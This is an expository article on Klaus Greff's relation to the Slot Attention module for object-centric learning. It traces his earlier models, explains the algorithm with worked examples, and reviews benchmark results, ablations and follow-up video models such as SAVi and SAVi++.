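# Klaus Greff and Slot Attention: his part in the method and its influence

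## What the publication record says about Greff and Slot Attention

Slot Attention is a neural network module that sorts the features of an image into a small set of vectors, ideally one for each object in the picture. Klaus Greff, a machine-learning researcher at Google, did not co-write the paper that introduced it. *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention* (2020) lists eight authors, with Francesco Locatello first and Thomas Kipf last. The other six are Dirk Weissenborn, Thomas Unterthiner, Aravindh Mahendran, Georg Heigold, Jakob Uszkoreit and Alexey Dosovitskiy. The proceedings of NeurIPS 2020, the machine-learning conference where the paper appeared, give the same list.

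The related US patent application, *Object-centric learning with slot attention* (2021), lists the same eight people as inventors. The page *Klaus Greff* on dblp, a computer-science bibliography, lists publications from 2012 to 2025 but not the Slot Attention paper. In *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* (2020), Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber surveyed methods for finding objects and credited Slot Attention to Locatello and colleagues. Greff's doctoral thesis, *Towards Unsupervised Multi-Object Perception in Neural Networks* (2022), presents four methods that he developed with co-authors, and Slot Attention is not one of them.

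He does appear in the acknowledgements. Locatello and colleagues thank six people for "helpful discussions", and Greff is one of the six.

Authorship records cannot show who influenced whom in conversation, and Greff had close working ties to Slot Attention's authors. By December 2020 he listed Google Research's Brain Team as his affiliation, the same team as seven of the eight authors (Locatello had been an intern at Google). In November 2020 he had posted a preprint on object-centric video models with two of the eight, Dosovitskiy and Kipf, and he later co-authored SAVi, a video version of Slot Attention, with four of them. The acknowledgement does not indicate what the discussions were about. Any estimate of his influence on the module therefore has to rest on what he had already published and how much of it appears in the design.

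### Objects, slots and scores

Object-centric learning means training a network to represent a scene as separate objects instead of one undivided description. Greff and colleagues use fruit to illustrate the problem with an undivided description. If a network has one feature each for "red", "green", "apple" and "pear", a red apple next to a green pear activates all four, but so does a green apple next to a red pear. The features don't show which color belongs to which fruit. This is a small case of the binding problem, which is how a network can group information that belongs together and keep it apart from the rest.

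The simplest remedy is a small set of interchangeable vectors called slots, each meant to hold the description of one object. All slots use the same format, so it makes no difference to later processing whether the apple is in slot 2 and the pear in slot 5, or the other way round. To see what a slot represents, researchers look at its mask, an image-sized grid of numbers between 0 and 1 that gives the slot's share of each pixel.

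Two scores measure how good the masks are. FG-ARI, the adjusted Rand index on foreground pixels, compares the model's grouping with the true labelling, based on whether each pair of object pixels is grouped together or apart. It is scaled so that random grouping scores about 0 and a perfect match scores 100%. In a picture of a cube and a ball, a model scores 100% if it puts the cube's pixels in one slot and the ball's in another, regardless of which slot holds which object. It scores 0 if it puts both objects in the same slot.

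FG-ARI ignores the background, so a mask can spill far into it without lowering the score. Mean best overlap (mBO) does penalise the spill. For each true object, it takes the best-fitting predicted mask and divides the area they share by the area they cover together, then averages the results over all objects. If the cube takes up 100 pixels and its mask covers those plus 100 pixels of table, the cube's overlap is 50%. If the ball's mask is perfect, mBO is 75%.

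### Greff's models before Slot Attention

Locatello and colleagues cite four papers that Greff co-wrote between 2016 and 2019. The earliest, *Tagger* (Greff, Rasmus and colleagues, 2016), runs several copies of one network side by side on an image with added noise. Each copy keeps its own estimate of the clean image and its own mask, and at every pixel the masks sum to one across the copies. In each round, the network takes its previous estimates and a measure of the remaining error, and produces better estimates. It is trained only to remove the noise, with no information about where the objects are, but splitting the picture into coherent parts makes that task easier. The test images were tiny and showed either three simple shapes or two overlapping textured digits.

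Tagger had no compact vector for each object. Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2017), in *Neural Expectation Maximization*, supplied one. In their model (N-EM for short) every object $k$ has a vector $\theta_k$, and a network turns that vector into a prediction $\psi_{i,k}$ for each pixel $i$. Two steps then alternate. One computes

$$\gamma_{i,k} = P(z_{i,k}=1 \mid x_i, \psi_i),$$

the probability that object $k$ produced pixel $i$, given how well each object's prediction fits the pixel's actual value $x_i$. The other nudges each $\theta_k$ so that its predictions better fit the pixels it now owns. Every operation is differentiable, so ordinary gradient training can run through the whole loop.

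A variant that replaced the second step with a recurrent network did much better on still images of three shapes, scoring 0.826 against 0.475 on a measure of grouping where 0 is random and 1 is perfect. On videos of three moving shapes it scored 0.970. These were all black-and-white toy images, and the method later failed on coloured scenes. *Relational Neural Expectation Maximization* (van Steenkiste, Greff and colleagues, 2018) let the object vectors affect one another. For each pair of objects, the model computes an effect and a weight for whether the two interact at all. After training on videos of four bouncing balls, the model also worked on scenes with six to eight.

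IODINE is the one that matters most here. Greff, Lopez Kaufman and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-Object Representation Learning with Iterative Variational Inference*, built it for coloured, rendered 3D scenes, and it works in a loop:

1. **Guess.** Each slot starts from a learned Gaussian distribution over possible object descriptions, and the model draws one description $z_k$ from it.
2. **Decode.** A decoder with the same weights for every slot turns $z_k$ into a full-size picture $\mu_k$ of the object and a mask $m_k$. It does so by copying the vector to every position of a grid, adding the coordinates, and applying convolutional layers. A softmax across the slots makes the masks sum to one at each pixel.
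3. **Compare.** The model works out how probable the real image is under its current slots,
$$p(x \mid z) = \prod_i \sum_k m_{ik}\, \mathcal{N}(x_i; \mu_{ik}, \sigma^2).$$
A pixel counts as well explained if the slot whose mask covers it also predicts roughly the right colour. The model also computes gradients, which indicate how each slot should change to explain the image better.
4. **Revise.** A second network takes in the image, the reconstructions, the masks and the gradients, and puts out a correction to each slot's distribution. The model draws again and returns to step 2.

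IODINE starts with a guess about the whole image and refines it over repeated rounds because the slots depend on one another. Any slot could in principle explain any pixel, and once one slot has accounted for a pixel, the others no longer need to. In one of the paper's examples, two slots begin on the same large cylinder and drift apart over the rounds until they cover different objects. *Benchmarking Unsupervised Object Representations for Video Sequences* (2020), a comparison of several such models, contrasts this approach with that of MONet, a rival model that uses spatial attention to segment the image recurrently.

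Greff and colleagues trained IODINE on scenes with at most six objects and found that it could still separate nine, given extra slots. It also handled green spheres when its training images had contained green things and spheres but never green spheres. IODINE required a lot of computation because every round needs a full decoding and a backward pass through the decoder. The backward pass alone took about a fifth of the total computation. IODINE also failed on ImageNet, a large collection of ordinary photos, where it mostly grouped regions of similar colour.

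### What the 2020 paper kept and what it replaced

Locatello and colleagues call IODINE the model closest to theirs, and they inherit its type of decoder, which draws each slot separately and blends the results with masks that sum to one. They also describe their reconstruction loss as the same as IODINE's, which is only roughly right. Slot Attention minimises the squared error between the image and its reconstruction, whereas IODINE's loss uses the mixture probability in step 3 and adds a penalty (a KL divergence) on slot distributions that stray from a prior.

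Slot Attention replaced IODINE's loop, in which each revision of the slots depends on the decoded image. It encodes the image once, and the slots then compete for the resulting features over a few rounds of attention, with no decoding in between. This made training several times faster at similar or better accuracy. It also means that the module can produce slots without a decoder, which IODINE cannot do.

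Greff's earlier work contributed to Slot Attention, though less than a list of four citations might suggest. The decoder had come to IODINE from an earlier paper that four of his co-authors (Watters, Matthey, Burgess and Lerchner) wrote without him. The competition between slots somewhat resembles N-EM, where the $\gamma_{i,k}$ sum to one across objects at each pixel, while Slot Attention's weights sum to one across slots for each image feature. But Locatello and colleagues relate that competition to soft k-means clustering and to the routing used in capsule networks, neither of which comes from Greff. His clearest influence is on the overall template, in which identical slots start out unassigned, divide up an image over several rounds, and together reconstruct it. Greff had spent four years on versions of that template, though other groups were working on related models at the same time.

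### Greff's case for objects

*On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* came out about six months after the first version of the Slot Attention paper and explains the reasons behind the template. Greff and colleagues divide the binding problem into three parts. Segregation is forming objects from raw input. Representation is keeping the objects' descriptions separate, but in a common format so that a network can compare them. Composition is using those descriptions to build new inferences, predictions and behaviour. Greff's own models and Slot Attention deal mainly with segregation and representation.

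All of this needs a notion of an object that a network could learn without labels. Greff and his co-authors define objects by predictability, leaving aside what objects really are. If something hides half of a balloon in front of a forest, you can fill in the missing half from the half you see. If it hides the whole balloon, you can't tell from the forest that the balloon is there. A balloon's parts are therefore easy to predict from one another but hard to predict from the surroundings, and a good division of the scene follows these "borders of predictability". Greff and colleagues had already used the idea in 2017, when they treated an object as the common cause of its pixels, and Greff makes it the starting point of the methods in his thesis. The definition allows more than one right answer, since someone carrying a stack of chairs can treat it as one object while someone counting the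 chairs treats it as several.

Greff and colleagues argue that people generalize to unfamiliar situations by recombining familiar parts, and that a network can do the same only if its parts are separate and reusable. In an ordinary network, the architecture and trained weights largely fix how information flows, so the network cannot regroup it to suit a new scene. As evidence, they cite agents trained on the video game Breakout that could not cope with a shifted paddle or an extra wall, and image classifiers that rely more on texture than shape. These failures don't by themselves identify the cause. Narrow training data could also produce them, and Greff and colleagues had partly explained IODINE's trouble with ImageNet that way.

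Greff and colleagues also address the objection that the special machinery is unnecessary because object-level features emerge by themselves when a network trains on an ordinary task. For vision, they answer that such a feature is really "a texture detector highly correlated with an object", a phrase they borrow from Olah and colleagues. Greff repeated this answer in his thesis two years later.

This is a fair answer for the image classifiers of the time. A unit that responds to fur may track dogs quite reliably and still be useless for telling one dog from two. The answer is shakier as a claim about neural networks in general. In the same paper, Greff and his co-authors grant that networks without built-in objects had done well at language modelling, translation and symbolic integration, which they call inherently symbolic domains. They also count self-attention models, the family that includes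 the Transformer, among the architectures that already have slots of a kind. If so, the dispute is only over whether a designer has to push slots towards holding one object each, or whether enough training on ordinary tasks would get them there anyway. The networks they cite date from 2020 or earlier, so those networks' failures cannot decide that question for the much larger ones that came after.

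## How Slot Attention works and what the 2020 experiments found

Slot Attention sits between an image encoder and the part of a larger system that uses the slots. In the 2020 experiments, the encoder was a small convolutional network that turned an image into a grid of feature vectors, one for each position. The module treats these vectors as an unordered set, so Locatello and colleagues first added a learned code to each vector to mark its distance from the four edges of the image.

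### The algorithm

The module takes in $N$ features and puts out $K$ slots:

1. It draws the starting slots at random from a single Gaussian distribution. All slots share the distribution's mean and spread, which the network learns in training.
2. Three learned linear maps produce a key and a value for each feature and a query for each slot. Keys and queries measure how well a feature matches a slot, and the value is the information that the feature contributes.
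3. Each feature gets a score for each slot, which is the dot product of key and query divided by $\sqrt{D}$, where $D$ is the length of the two vectors. The division keeps long vectors from producing huge scores, which would give each feature entirely to one slot.
4. A softmax turns each feature's scores into positive weights that sum to one across the slots.
5. Each slot's update is the mean of the features' values, weighted by that slot's share of each feature.
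6. A gated recurrent unit (GRU), a small network that learns how much of its old state to keep, combines the update with the slot's previous contents. An optional multi-layer perceptron (MLP) then adjusts the result.
7. The new slots go back to step 2. Training uses three rounds.

Steps 3 and 4 are the paper's first equation:

$$\mathrm{attn}_{i,j} = \frac{e^{M_{i,j}}}{\sum_{l} e^{M_{i,l}}}, \qquad M = \frac{1}{\sqrt{D}}\, k(\mathrm{inputs}) \cdot q(\mathrm{slots})^{T}$$

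Here $i$ is a feature, $j$ is a slot, and the sum runs over all slots. Step 5 is the second equation, where the sum runs over all features:

$$\mathrm{updates} = W^{T} \cdot v(\mathrm{inputs}), \qquad W_{i,j} = \frac{\mathrm{attn}_{i,j}}{\sum_{l=1}^{N} \mathrm{attn}_{l,j}}$$

Suppose an image has three patches, a, b and c, with values 0, 5 and 10. Slot 1 scores them 2, 1 and 0, and slot 2 scores them 0, 1 and 2. For patch a, the softmax gives slot 1 a weight of $e^2/(e^2+e^0) \approx 0.881$. The slots split patch b evenly, and slot 1 gets 0.119 of patch c. Slot 1's update is therefore

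$$\frac{0.881 \times 0 + 0.5 \times 5 + 0.119 \times 10}{0.881 + 0.5 + 0.119} \approx 2.46.$$

If slot 2's score for patch a rises from 0 to 2, slot 1's weight on that patch falls to 0.5 and its update moves to about 3.30, even though slot 1's own scores haven't changed. The slots compete in the sense that when one matches a patch better, the others get less of it.

Ordinary attention, as in the Transformer, normalises over the inputs instead. Slot 1's weights would then be 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, and its update would be about 2.12 before and after the change, because the slots cannot affect one another. Two slots with similar queries could both end up on the same object, with nothing to push them apart.

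All slots share the same linear maps, GRU and MLP, so no slot can specialise in red things or the top left corner, and any slot can take any object. Locatello and colleagues prove that reordering the starting slots reorders the output in the same way and changes nothing else, while reordering the input features has no effect. The slots differ only in their random starting vectors, so two slots that started identical would get identical updates in every round and stay identical. Sharing parameters also lets the number of slots change after training, since an extra slot is one more draw from the same Gaussian.

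### Finding objects without labels

For the main experiment, the team attached an IODINE-style decoder and trained the whole network, without labels or masks, to minimise the error in the reconstructed image. The images came from three synthetic collections: CLEVR6 (rendered 3D scenes with three to six cubes, spheres and cylinders), Multi-dSprites (up to five flat coloured shapes) and Tetrominoes (three Tetris-like pieces). They compared the decoder's masks with the true ones on 320 test images per collection.

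These are FG-ARI scores in percent, given as means and standard deviations over five random seeds. The numbers for IODINE and MONet come from Greff's IODINE paper. Slot MLP is a control that replaces the Slot Attention module with an ordinary network whose slots have a fixed order.

| Model | CLEVR6 | Multi-dSprites | Tetrominoes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slot Attention | 98.8 ± 0.3 | 91.3 ± 0.3 | 99.5 ± 0.2 (one failed run excluded) |
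| IODINE | 98.8 ± 0.0 | 76.7 ± 5.6 | 99.2 ± 0.4 |
| MONet | 96.2 ± 0.6 | 90.4 ± 0.8 | no score |
| Slot MLP | 60.4 ± 6.6 | 60.3 ± 1.8 | 25.1 ± 34.3 |

In the failed Tetrominoes run, the model cut the image into stripes. Its reconstruction error on the training images was much higher than in the other runs, so someone could have spotted the failure without the true masks.

Before the final test, Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues used the true masks only to choose the learning rate and batch size. They report in *Supplementary Material for Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention* that they based this choice on the FG-ARI on 320 CLEVR training images. This is a small amount of supervision, but a user with no masks could not have tuned the model this way.

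By this score, Greff's IODINE had already more or less solved CLEVR6 and Tetrominoes. Slot Attention clearly outperformed IODINE only on Multi-dSprites, where MONet was about a point behind Slot Attention. The larger advance was in speed and memory use. On eight GPUs, training on CLEVR6 took about 24 hours for Slot Attention and about 7 days for IODINE. A single GPU with 16 GB of memory could process 64 images at a time with Slot Attention, compared with 4 for IODINE.

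In *ClevrTex*, Karazija, Laina and Rupprecht (2021) later found a smaller gap. On the same type of GPU, Slot Attention took 290 GPU hours and IODINE took 808, a factor of about 2.8 instead of 7. The exact ratio depends on the hardware and on how many steps each model trains for, but Slot Attention used much less compute in both comparisons.

### Predicting properties from labels

The second experiment was supervised. Each image showed three to ten CLEVR objects and came with a list of their positions, shapes, materials, colours and sizes. A small network, the same for every slot, predicted one object's properties from each of ten slots. Neither the slots nor the list has a meaningful order, so an algorithm matched predictions to objects to minimise the total error.

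Locatello and colleagues measured average precision, counting a prediction as correct only if the shape, material, colour and size were all right and the predicted position was close enough to the true one. With no limit on distance, they report 94.3% for Slot Attention and 85.2% for DSPN, an earlier set-prediction method, even though DSPN had a much deeper image encoder. Slot MLP reached 19.8%. In a scene whose coordinates run from −3 to 3, a distance limit of 0.5 lowered Slot Attention to 56.0% and DSPN to 47.4%, and a limit of 0.25 left both at 10.8%. The slots therefore described these four properties of each object accurately but its position only roughly.

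The labels contained no masks, but the attention weights still divided the picture by object, with an ARI of 78.0% against the true masks. A model can therefore learn to separate objects into slots from a task other than reconstruction, as long as the task requires one answer per object.

### More objects than in training

To test whether the number of slots can change after training, Locatello and colleagues trained on CLEVR6 with seven slots and then used eleven slots on scenes with up to ten objects. Segmentation remained strong, and it improved when the module ran for more than the three rounds used in training, especially in the crowded scenes. In the property task, a model trained on scenes with at most six objects became gradually less precise as the number of objects rose to ten.

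Krimmel, Achterhold and Stueckler (2024), in *Attention Normalization Impacts Cardinality Generalization in Slot Attention*, repeated the object discovery test with a range of slot counts and found that segmentation worsened beyond about nine slots. They trace the problem to the weighted mean. In the three-patch example, a slot gets an update of 5 whether its weight on every patch is 0.95 or 0.05. The mean discards information about how much of the image a slot holds, and they prove that no general formula can recover that share from the update.

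Their remedy is to add up the weighted values and divide by a fixed number, such as the number of features, so that a slot with little of the image gets a small update. This held up better as slots were added. On harder synthetic scenes with up to 23 textured objects, models trained on at most six objects scored 79.7% with the scaled sum and 74.1% with the mean. Training was less reliable with the sum, though. On CLEVR6, all five runs with the mean found objects, but two of the five with the sum divided the image by region instead. Krimmel and colleagues left those two runs out of the analysis.

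*Dual-State Slot Attention* (2026) describes a related fault in video. When an object is hidden, its slot gets only weak weights, around 0.05. The mean in the second equation scales them up as if the slot had won those features, which partly undoes the competition set up by the first equation. The slot then absorbs parts of other objects or of the background.

### Which parts matter

The 2020 team also removed or replaced the module's parts one at a time. Applying the softmax over the inputs instead of the slots, which removes the competition between slots, made performance much worse on both tasks. Because the encoder, decoder and training data stayed the same, this is the paper's most direct evidence that competition separates the objects.

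Replacing the weighted mean with a plain sum also lowered the scores considerably, but layer normalisation, which rescales each update to a standard size, recovered most of the loss. This fits later results from Krimmel and colleagues, who suspect that the 2020 sum was not scaled at all. A CLEVR image has 16,384 features, so an unscaled sum can become very large. The 2020 ablation therefore probably tested badly scaled updates more than sums in general.

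Other changes had smaller effects or pulled in different directions:

- Using the update directly as the new slot, without the GRU, made results noticeably worse.
- Giving each slot its own learned starting distribution helped slightly with property prediction and hurt object discovery. It also rules out adding slots later without retraining.
- Training with more than one round clearly helped. More than three rounds slowed learning, so the model scored lower after the same number of steps.
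- Training on CLEVR6 with eleven slots instead of seven was slightly harmful for object discovery, so a rough upper limit on the number of objects is enough.

In the most informative ablation, Locatello and colleagues removed the GRU, the layer normalisation and the learned keys, queries and values together, leaving soft k-means with a dot product in place of distance. Soft k-means is a classic clustering method that repeatedly divides each data point among several cluster centres according to how close they are, then moves each centre to the weighted mean of its points. Here the slots are the centres. This version scored 75.5 ± 3.8% on CLEVR6, against 98.8 ± 0.3% for the full module. Plain clustering therefore achieves a large part of the full score, and the learned parts add about 23 points, though removing them together doesn't show how much each one contributes.

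The learned parts seem to matter less when the features are already good. In *Understanding Clustering in Slot Attention via Particle Dynamics*, Joy, Rasal and colleagues (2026) ran essentially the same stripped-down module on PASCAL VOC photographs. They took the features from DINO, an image network trained without human labels, and kept it fixed. The module reached an mBO of 37.4% on individual objects, against 38.3% for full Slot Attention. The gap was wider for the decoder's masks, at 32.2% against 35.3%. In the CLEVR6 test, the encoder had to learn its features from scratch alongside the grouping, which probably explains why the learned parts made much more difference there. Joy and colleagues used only one dataset and one encoder, so this explanation still needs a direct test.

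They also tried the stripped-down module with an unscaled sum. Slots fell out of use one after another until only a few held anything. This broken version still had the highest FG-ARI of the six methods they compared, 49.9%, because FG-ARI ignores the background. Its mBO was only 19.2%.

### What tests on rendered shapes can establish

Locatello and colleagues state several limits of the method. It treats the background like any object, because every slot has the same format. The module has no built-in notion of an object, so it may group by object, colour or region, and only the training task influences which. The position code is absolute, so shifting the whole scene sideways does not simply shift the result. Slots influence one another only through the softmax, which could be too little for objects that interact.

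In the 2020 paper's own pictures, Slot Attention usually spread the plain grey background over all slots. Of five models trained with eleven slots, only one put the background in a slot of its own. FG-ARI doesn't measure this because it excludes the background. Karazija and colleagues added a stricter score, related to mBO, that pairs each true region with one mask and includes the background. On ordinary CLEVR, Slot Attention had an FG-ARI of 95.9% but only 36.6 ± 24.8% on the stricter score, while IODINE had 93.8% and 45.1 ± 17.9%. The stricter scores vary too much between runs to rank the two methods, but the claim that Slot Attention matches or beats IODINE depends on leaving the background out.

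Synthetic images come with exact true masks, and researchers can change one thing at a time, which is why the softmax ablation is convincing. But every CLEVR object has a single colour, so a model that groups pixels by colour can score almost as well as one that has learned something about objects.

The 2020 team checked for this in two ways. On a greyscale version of CLEVR6, Slot Attention still scored 98.5%, although objects in greyscale can still differ in brightness. On white shapes against black, with only outlines to go by, it scored 69.4%, down from 91.3% with colour. Some of that drop is unavoidable because two overlapping white shapes have no visible border between them. Relational N-EM, which Greff had co-developed two years earlier, scored almost as high on the same images, at 68.5%.

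Karazija and colleagues tested the reliance on colour more directly by covering the objects and backgrounds with 60 materials such as brick, fabric and forest floor. Slot Attention's FG-ARI fell to 62.4%. It was 89.8% with textured backgrounds and plain objects, and 43.6% with textured objects on a constant background of mossy grass. Texture on the objects therefore seems to lower the score more than texture in the background. On the fully textured scenes, IODINE scored slightly lower on FG-ARI, at 59.5%, but higher on the stricter score, at 29.2% against Slot Attention's 22.6%. Locatello and colleagues had predicted this kind of trouble in 2020, because Slot Attention's decoder and loss resemble IODINE's.

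In *Generalization and Robustness Implications in Object-Centric Learning*, Dittadi, Papa and colleagues (2021) tested more than texture changes. They retrained Slot Attention and three other object-centric models on five synthetic datasets, with ten seeds each, and then altered the test images. Locatello is a co-author, so this test is broader but not fully independent. Giving one object a new colour or shape usually left the segmentation intact, though Slot Attention on Tetrominoes was an exception. Repainting one object in the style of Hokusai's *The Great Wave off Kanagawa* caused a moderate drop in some cases, and cropping the image often caused a large one.

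A small network could still predict the properties of unaltered objects from their slots about as well as before. Its predictions for the altered object were often much worse, and retraining it on the altered images helped little, so the problem was in the slots themselves. The damage was mostly limited to the altered object, as one would hope from a representation that keeps objects separate.

Dittadi and colleagues also point out that in all five datasets, each object's properties are independent of one another and of the other objects. In a kitchen, by contrast, cups tend to stand on saucers and handles are attached to pans. None of these tests can show how slots divide a scene in which some things regularly appear together.

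## The follow-up work Greff co-wrote, on video and the number of slots

Slot Attention did badly on textured objects partly because a model that reconstructs pixels can do well by grouping them by colour. Motion can help, because the stripes on a ball differ in colour but move together. In November 2021 Greff and eight colleagues at Google posted a model built on that idea, Slot Attention for Video (SAVi). Greff is the last-named author.

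### SAVi

Kipf, Elsayed and colleagues (2022), in *Conditional Object-Centric Learning from Video*, describe a model that goes through a video one frame at a time:

1. In the first frame, each slot gets a starting vector. It can come from a hint about one object, such as its centre, its mask or its bounding box (an upright rectangle around it). Without hints, the model draws the starting slots at random or learns them in training.
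2. An encoder turns the frame into features, and Slot Attention corrects the slots to fit them, usually in a single round.
3. A decoder of the same kind as in 2020 turns each slot into a mask and its share of the reconstruction target.
4. The slots exchange information through self-attention, which gives a prediction of their state in the next frame. The model then returns to step 2 with the predicted slots.

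Step 4 deals with a limit that Locatello and colleagues had named, that slots could influence one another only through the softmax.

The usual reconstruction target is optical flow, which records how far and in which direction each pixel has moved since the previous frame. SAVi predicts the flow from ordinary colour frames and never takes it as input, so the trained model can also segment a scene in which nothing moves.

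In the first test, Kipf and colleagues used neither hints nor flow. They trained SAVi to rebuild the pixels of CATER, a set of videos of plain geometric shapes. On video, FG-ARI treats an object's pixels across all frames as one group, so a model loses points if an object changes slots partway through. SAVi scored 92.8 ± 0.8%. Slot Attention scored 7.3% when it ran on each frame separately, because it starts each frame with new random slots and an object can end up in a different one. The low score mainly reflects these changes and doesn't mean that the module failed to find the objects in each frame. A video version of IODINE scored 66.8%, and a rival video model called SIMONe scored 91.8 ± 1.6%, too close to SAVi's score to tell which model did better. Objects in CATER don't interact, so the team left out the self-attention in step 4. SAVi's lead over frame-by-frame Slot Attention therefore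 came from carrying the slots forward.

MOVi++ was much harder. Its videos show up to ten scanned household objects, such as shoes and toys, in front of photographic backgrounds. The table gives FG-ARI and mean intersection over union (mIoU), which measures overlap, as mBO does, but compares each object with the slot that received its hint.

| Model on MOVi++ | FG-ARI (%) | mIoU (%) |
|---|---|---|
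| SIMONe, no hints | 32.7 | no score |
| SAVi, no hints | 47.6 | no score |
| SAVi, mask hints | 70.4 | 43.0 |
| SAVi, bounding-box hints | 77.4 | 45.9 |
| SAVi, centre hints | 78.3 | 43.5 |
| k-means clustering of the flow, centre hints | 32.6 | 9.3 |

A single point per object worked about as well as a full mask, and the point could be off by about 20% of the average object's size before scores began to fall. When Kipf and colleagues kept the box hints but used pixels instead of flow as the target, SAVi still handled simple shapes but found no meaningful objects in MOVi++. Flow estimated by another unsupervised network worked almost as well as exact flow from the renderer.

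The poor k-means result suggests that flow alone isn't enough to segment the objects. But only the objects move in these videos, so the flow does separate them from the background, and Kipf and colleagues accept that this is an indirect form of supervision. SAVi with box hints scored about 65.5% on a version of MOVi++ with a moving camera, where the background also has flow.

Training on flow also has a drawback. A model can predict how a ball moves without recording that it is red, so its slots can lack information about an object's appearance. Kipf and colleagues trained a small network to read each object's colour, shape and material from its slot, using the videos of simple shapes. The network was right 54.6% of the time when SAVi had learned from flow and 85.7% when SAVi had learned from pixels. Uniform guessing would get about 32%.

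They also repeated the 2020 test of competition between slots, using box hints and only the first six frames of each video. Normalising attention over the image features instead of the slots lowered mIoU from 54.3% to 11.4%, but FG-ARI only from 82.0% to 78.3%. The model still grouped the pixels roughly correctly, but the slots no longer held the objects marked by their hints. Competition seems to have mattered less for grouping than it had on still images, perhaps because the decoder's masks also have to sum to one across the slots.

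Greff had argued in 2020 that a scene can have more than one correct division into objects, and SAVi gave a small demonstration of this. It tracked a pair of green toy fists with a single slot when given one box around both, but with two slots when given a box around each, although the pair had always counted as one object in the training data. Kipf and colleagues showed only a couple of such examples and called the evidence anecdotal.

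### Kubric and the MOVi videos

Videos like these come from Kubric, an open-source program for generating synthetic images and video. Greff is the first author of the paper that describes it, *Kubric* (Greff, Belletti and colleagues, 2022). A user writes a short script that places objects in a scene at random. A physics engine simulates how they fall and collide, the 3D program Blender renders the frames, and Kubric exports them with exact masks, depth and optical flow. Nobody could label optical flow by hand in that much detail, and FG-ARI can't be computed without exact masks.

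The paper introduced five sets of test videos, MOVi-A to MOVi-E. MOVi-A has simple CLEVR-like shapes, MOVi-B adds more shapes and colours, and MOVi-C has scanned objects and real backgrounds. MOVi-D has up to 23 objects, most of them at rest, and MOVi-E adds a moving camera. Greff and colleagues reported these FG-ARI scores, in percent:

| Model | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAVi, no hints | 82.0 | 61.5 | 47.0 | 19.4 | 2.7 |
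| SAVi, bounding-box hints | 95.3 | 85.5 | 73.5 | 9.9 | 7.5 |
| SIMONe, no hints | 61.8 | 30.7 | 19.8 | 34.1 | 34.9 |

SAVi's performance fell gradually as the scenes became more realistic, then sharply once most objects stood still. An object at rest has no flow of its own, so giving it a slot doesn't help a model that only has to predict flow. Crowding could also have contributed, since MOVi-D is more crowded than MOVi-C, but it is unlikely to be the main cause because SIMONe, which reconstructs pixels, did better on MOVi-D than on MOVi-C.

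### Depth and real driving video

*SAVi++* (Elsayed, Mahendran and colleagues, 2022) added depth, the distance $d$ from the camera to each pixel, to the reconstruction target. Depth helps with objects that don't move, such as a parked car, which is closer to the camera than the wall behind it. The model predicts $\log(1+d)$ instead of $d$, which gives nearby objects more weight. The team also enlarged the encoder and trained on randomly cropped videos. According to the paper's list of contributions, Greff, one of six authors, worked on the comparison models, advised throughout and helped define the project, while four of the others developed the main model.

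With box hints, SAVi++ improved on SAVi's FG-ARI, raising it from 59.6% to 86.0% on MOVi-D and from 55.3% to 84.1% on MOVi-E. These SAVi scores are far higher than those in the Kubric paper, so scores are safe to compare only within one paper. Depth mattered most on MOVi-E. After the team removed part of the larger encoder and the cropping, also removing depth caused a severe drop in performance there. Using depth without flow still worked well on both datasets.

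The gains look smaller next to a trivial method that copies the first frame's boxes onto every later frame. On MOVi-D, where most objects don't move, copying reached an mIoU of 42.8%, compared with 22.7% for SAVi and 48.3% for SAVi++.

Elsayed and colleagues then used Waymo Open, a collection of videos filmed from cars in real traffic. The cars carried LiDAR, a laser sensor that measures distance at scattered points, and the model had to predict depth only at those points. Waymo Open had no true masks, so the team trained a small network to predict a bounding box from each slot and compared that box with the true one. Each test lasted ten frames, or about two seconds, and began with the true boxes as hints.

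| Model on Waymo Open | Overlap with true boxes (%) | Error in object centre (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the first boxes | 44.3 | 5.0 |
| SAVi trained on depth | 10.3 | 24.7 |
| SAVi++ | 49.7 | 4.4 |
| SAVi++, higher resolution | 51.9 | 3.9 |
| Supervised model | 67.6 | 1.1 |

Adding depth alone did not fix the original SAVi, so the larger encoder and the cropping must account for much of the improvement. SAVi++ tolerated errors of up to 40 cm in the depth signal, which suggests that cheaper sensors might be good enough. It beat copying by only about five points, though copying would presumably have done worse in a longer test.

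Without box hints, SAVi++ had a centre error of 6.9 ± 0.5%, only slightly lower than the 7.4 ± 0.2% for a version of SIMONe trained on depth. In 2022, SAVi++, a descendant of Slot Attention, could follow cars in real traffic without training on masks, but its best results required a depth sensor and someone to point out the objects first.

### Too many slots or too few

All these models need the number of slots to be fixed before training. Researchers usually set it to the largest number of objects in the data plus one for the background, which is easy with Kubric but impossible with a street scene. In *Sensitivity of Slot-Based Object-Centric Models to their Number of Slots*, Zimmermann, van Steenkiste and colleagues (2023) examined what happens when the number is wrong. Greff, the last author, co-led the project, helped host the internship it came from, and contributed to the writing.

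FG-ARI cannot tell a model that merges objects from one that splits them, so the team divided it into two scores. Consider every pair of object pixels. Let $p$ be the number of pairs that the model groups together, $t$ the number that truly belong together, $a$ the number that meet both conditions, and $e$ the value of $a$ expected by chance. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{a-e}{p-e}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{a-e}{t-e},$$

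and FG-ARI is their harmonic mean. Merging objects lowers precision, and splitting them lowers recall.

With three objects of four pixels each, a model that puts two of them in one slot has a precision of 35% and a recall of 100%, while a model that cuts every object in half has a precision of 100% and a recall of 27%. Their FG-ARI scores, 52% and 42%, don't show that the models made opposite mistakes.

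Zimmermann and colleagues trained and tested Slot Attention in 225 set-ups on CLEVR, each with three random seeds, varying the number of slots separately in training and testing. CLEVR scenes need at most eleven slots. Training with far too many slots kept precision high but lowered recall, as the model began to give the sides of a cube separate slots. Training with far too few lowered both scores, because the model merged some objects and split others. Changing the number of slots for testing did not fix either problem. SAVi showed the same pattern on CATER, MOVi-A and MOVi-C. On MOVi-A, a version with only four slots did worse than the others even in scenes with three objects, where four slots were enough.

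The number of slots used in testing mattered less. If a model had trained with about eleven, adding more at test time did little harm. Krimmel and colleagues later found a clearer decline, but their models had trained on scenes with at most six objects.

Reconstruction quality doesn't work as a way to choose the number of slots for unlabelled images. Across the CLEVR set-ups, it had a correlation of 0.88 with precision but only 0.45 with the overall score, so choosing by it would tend to favour models that cut objects into pieces.

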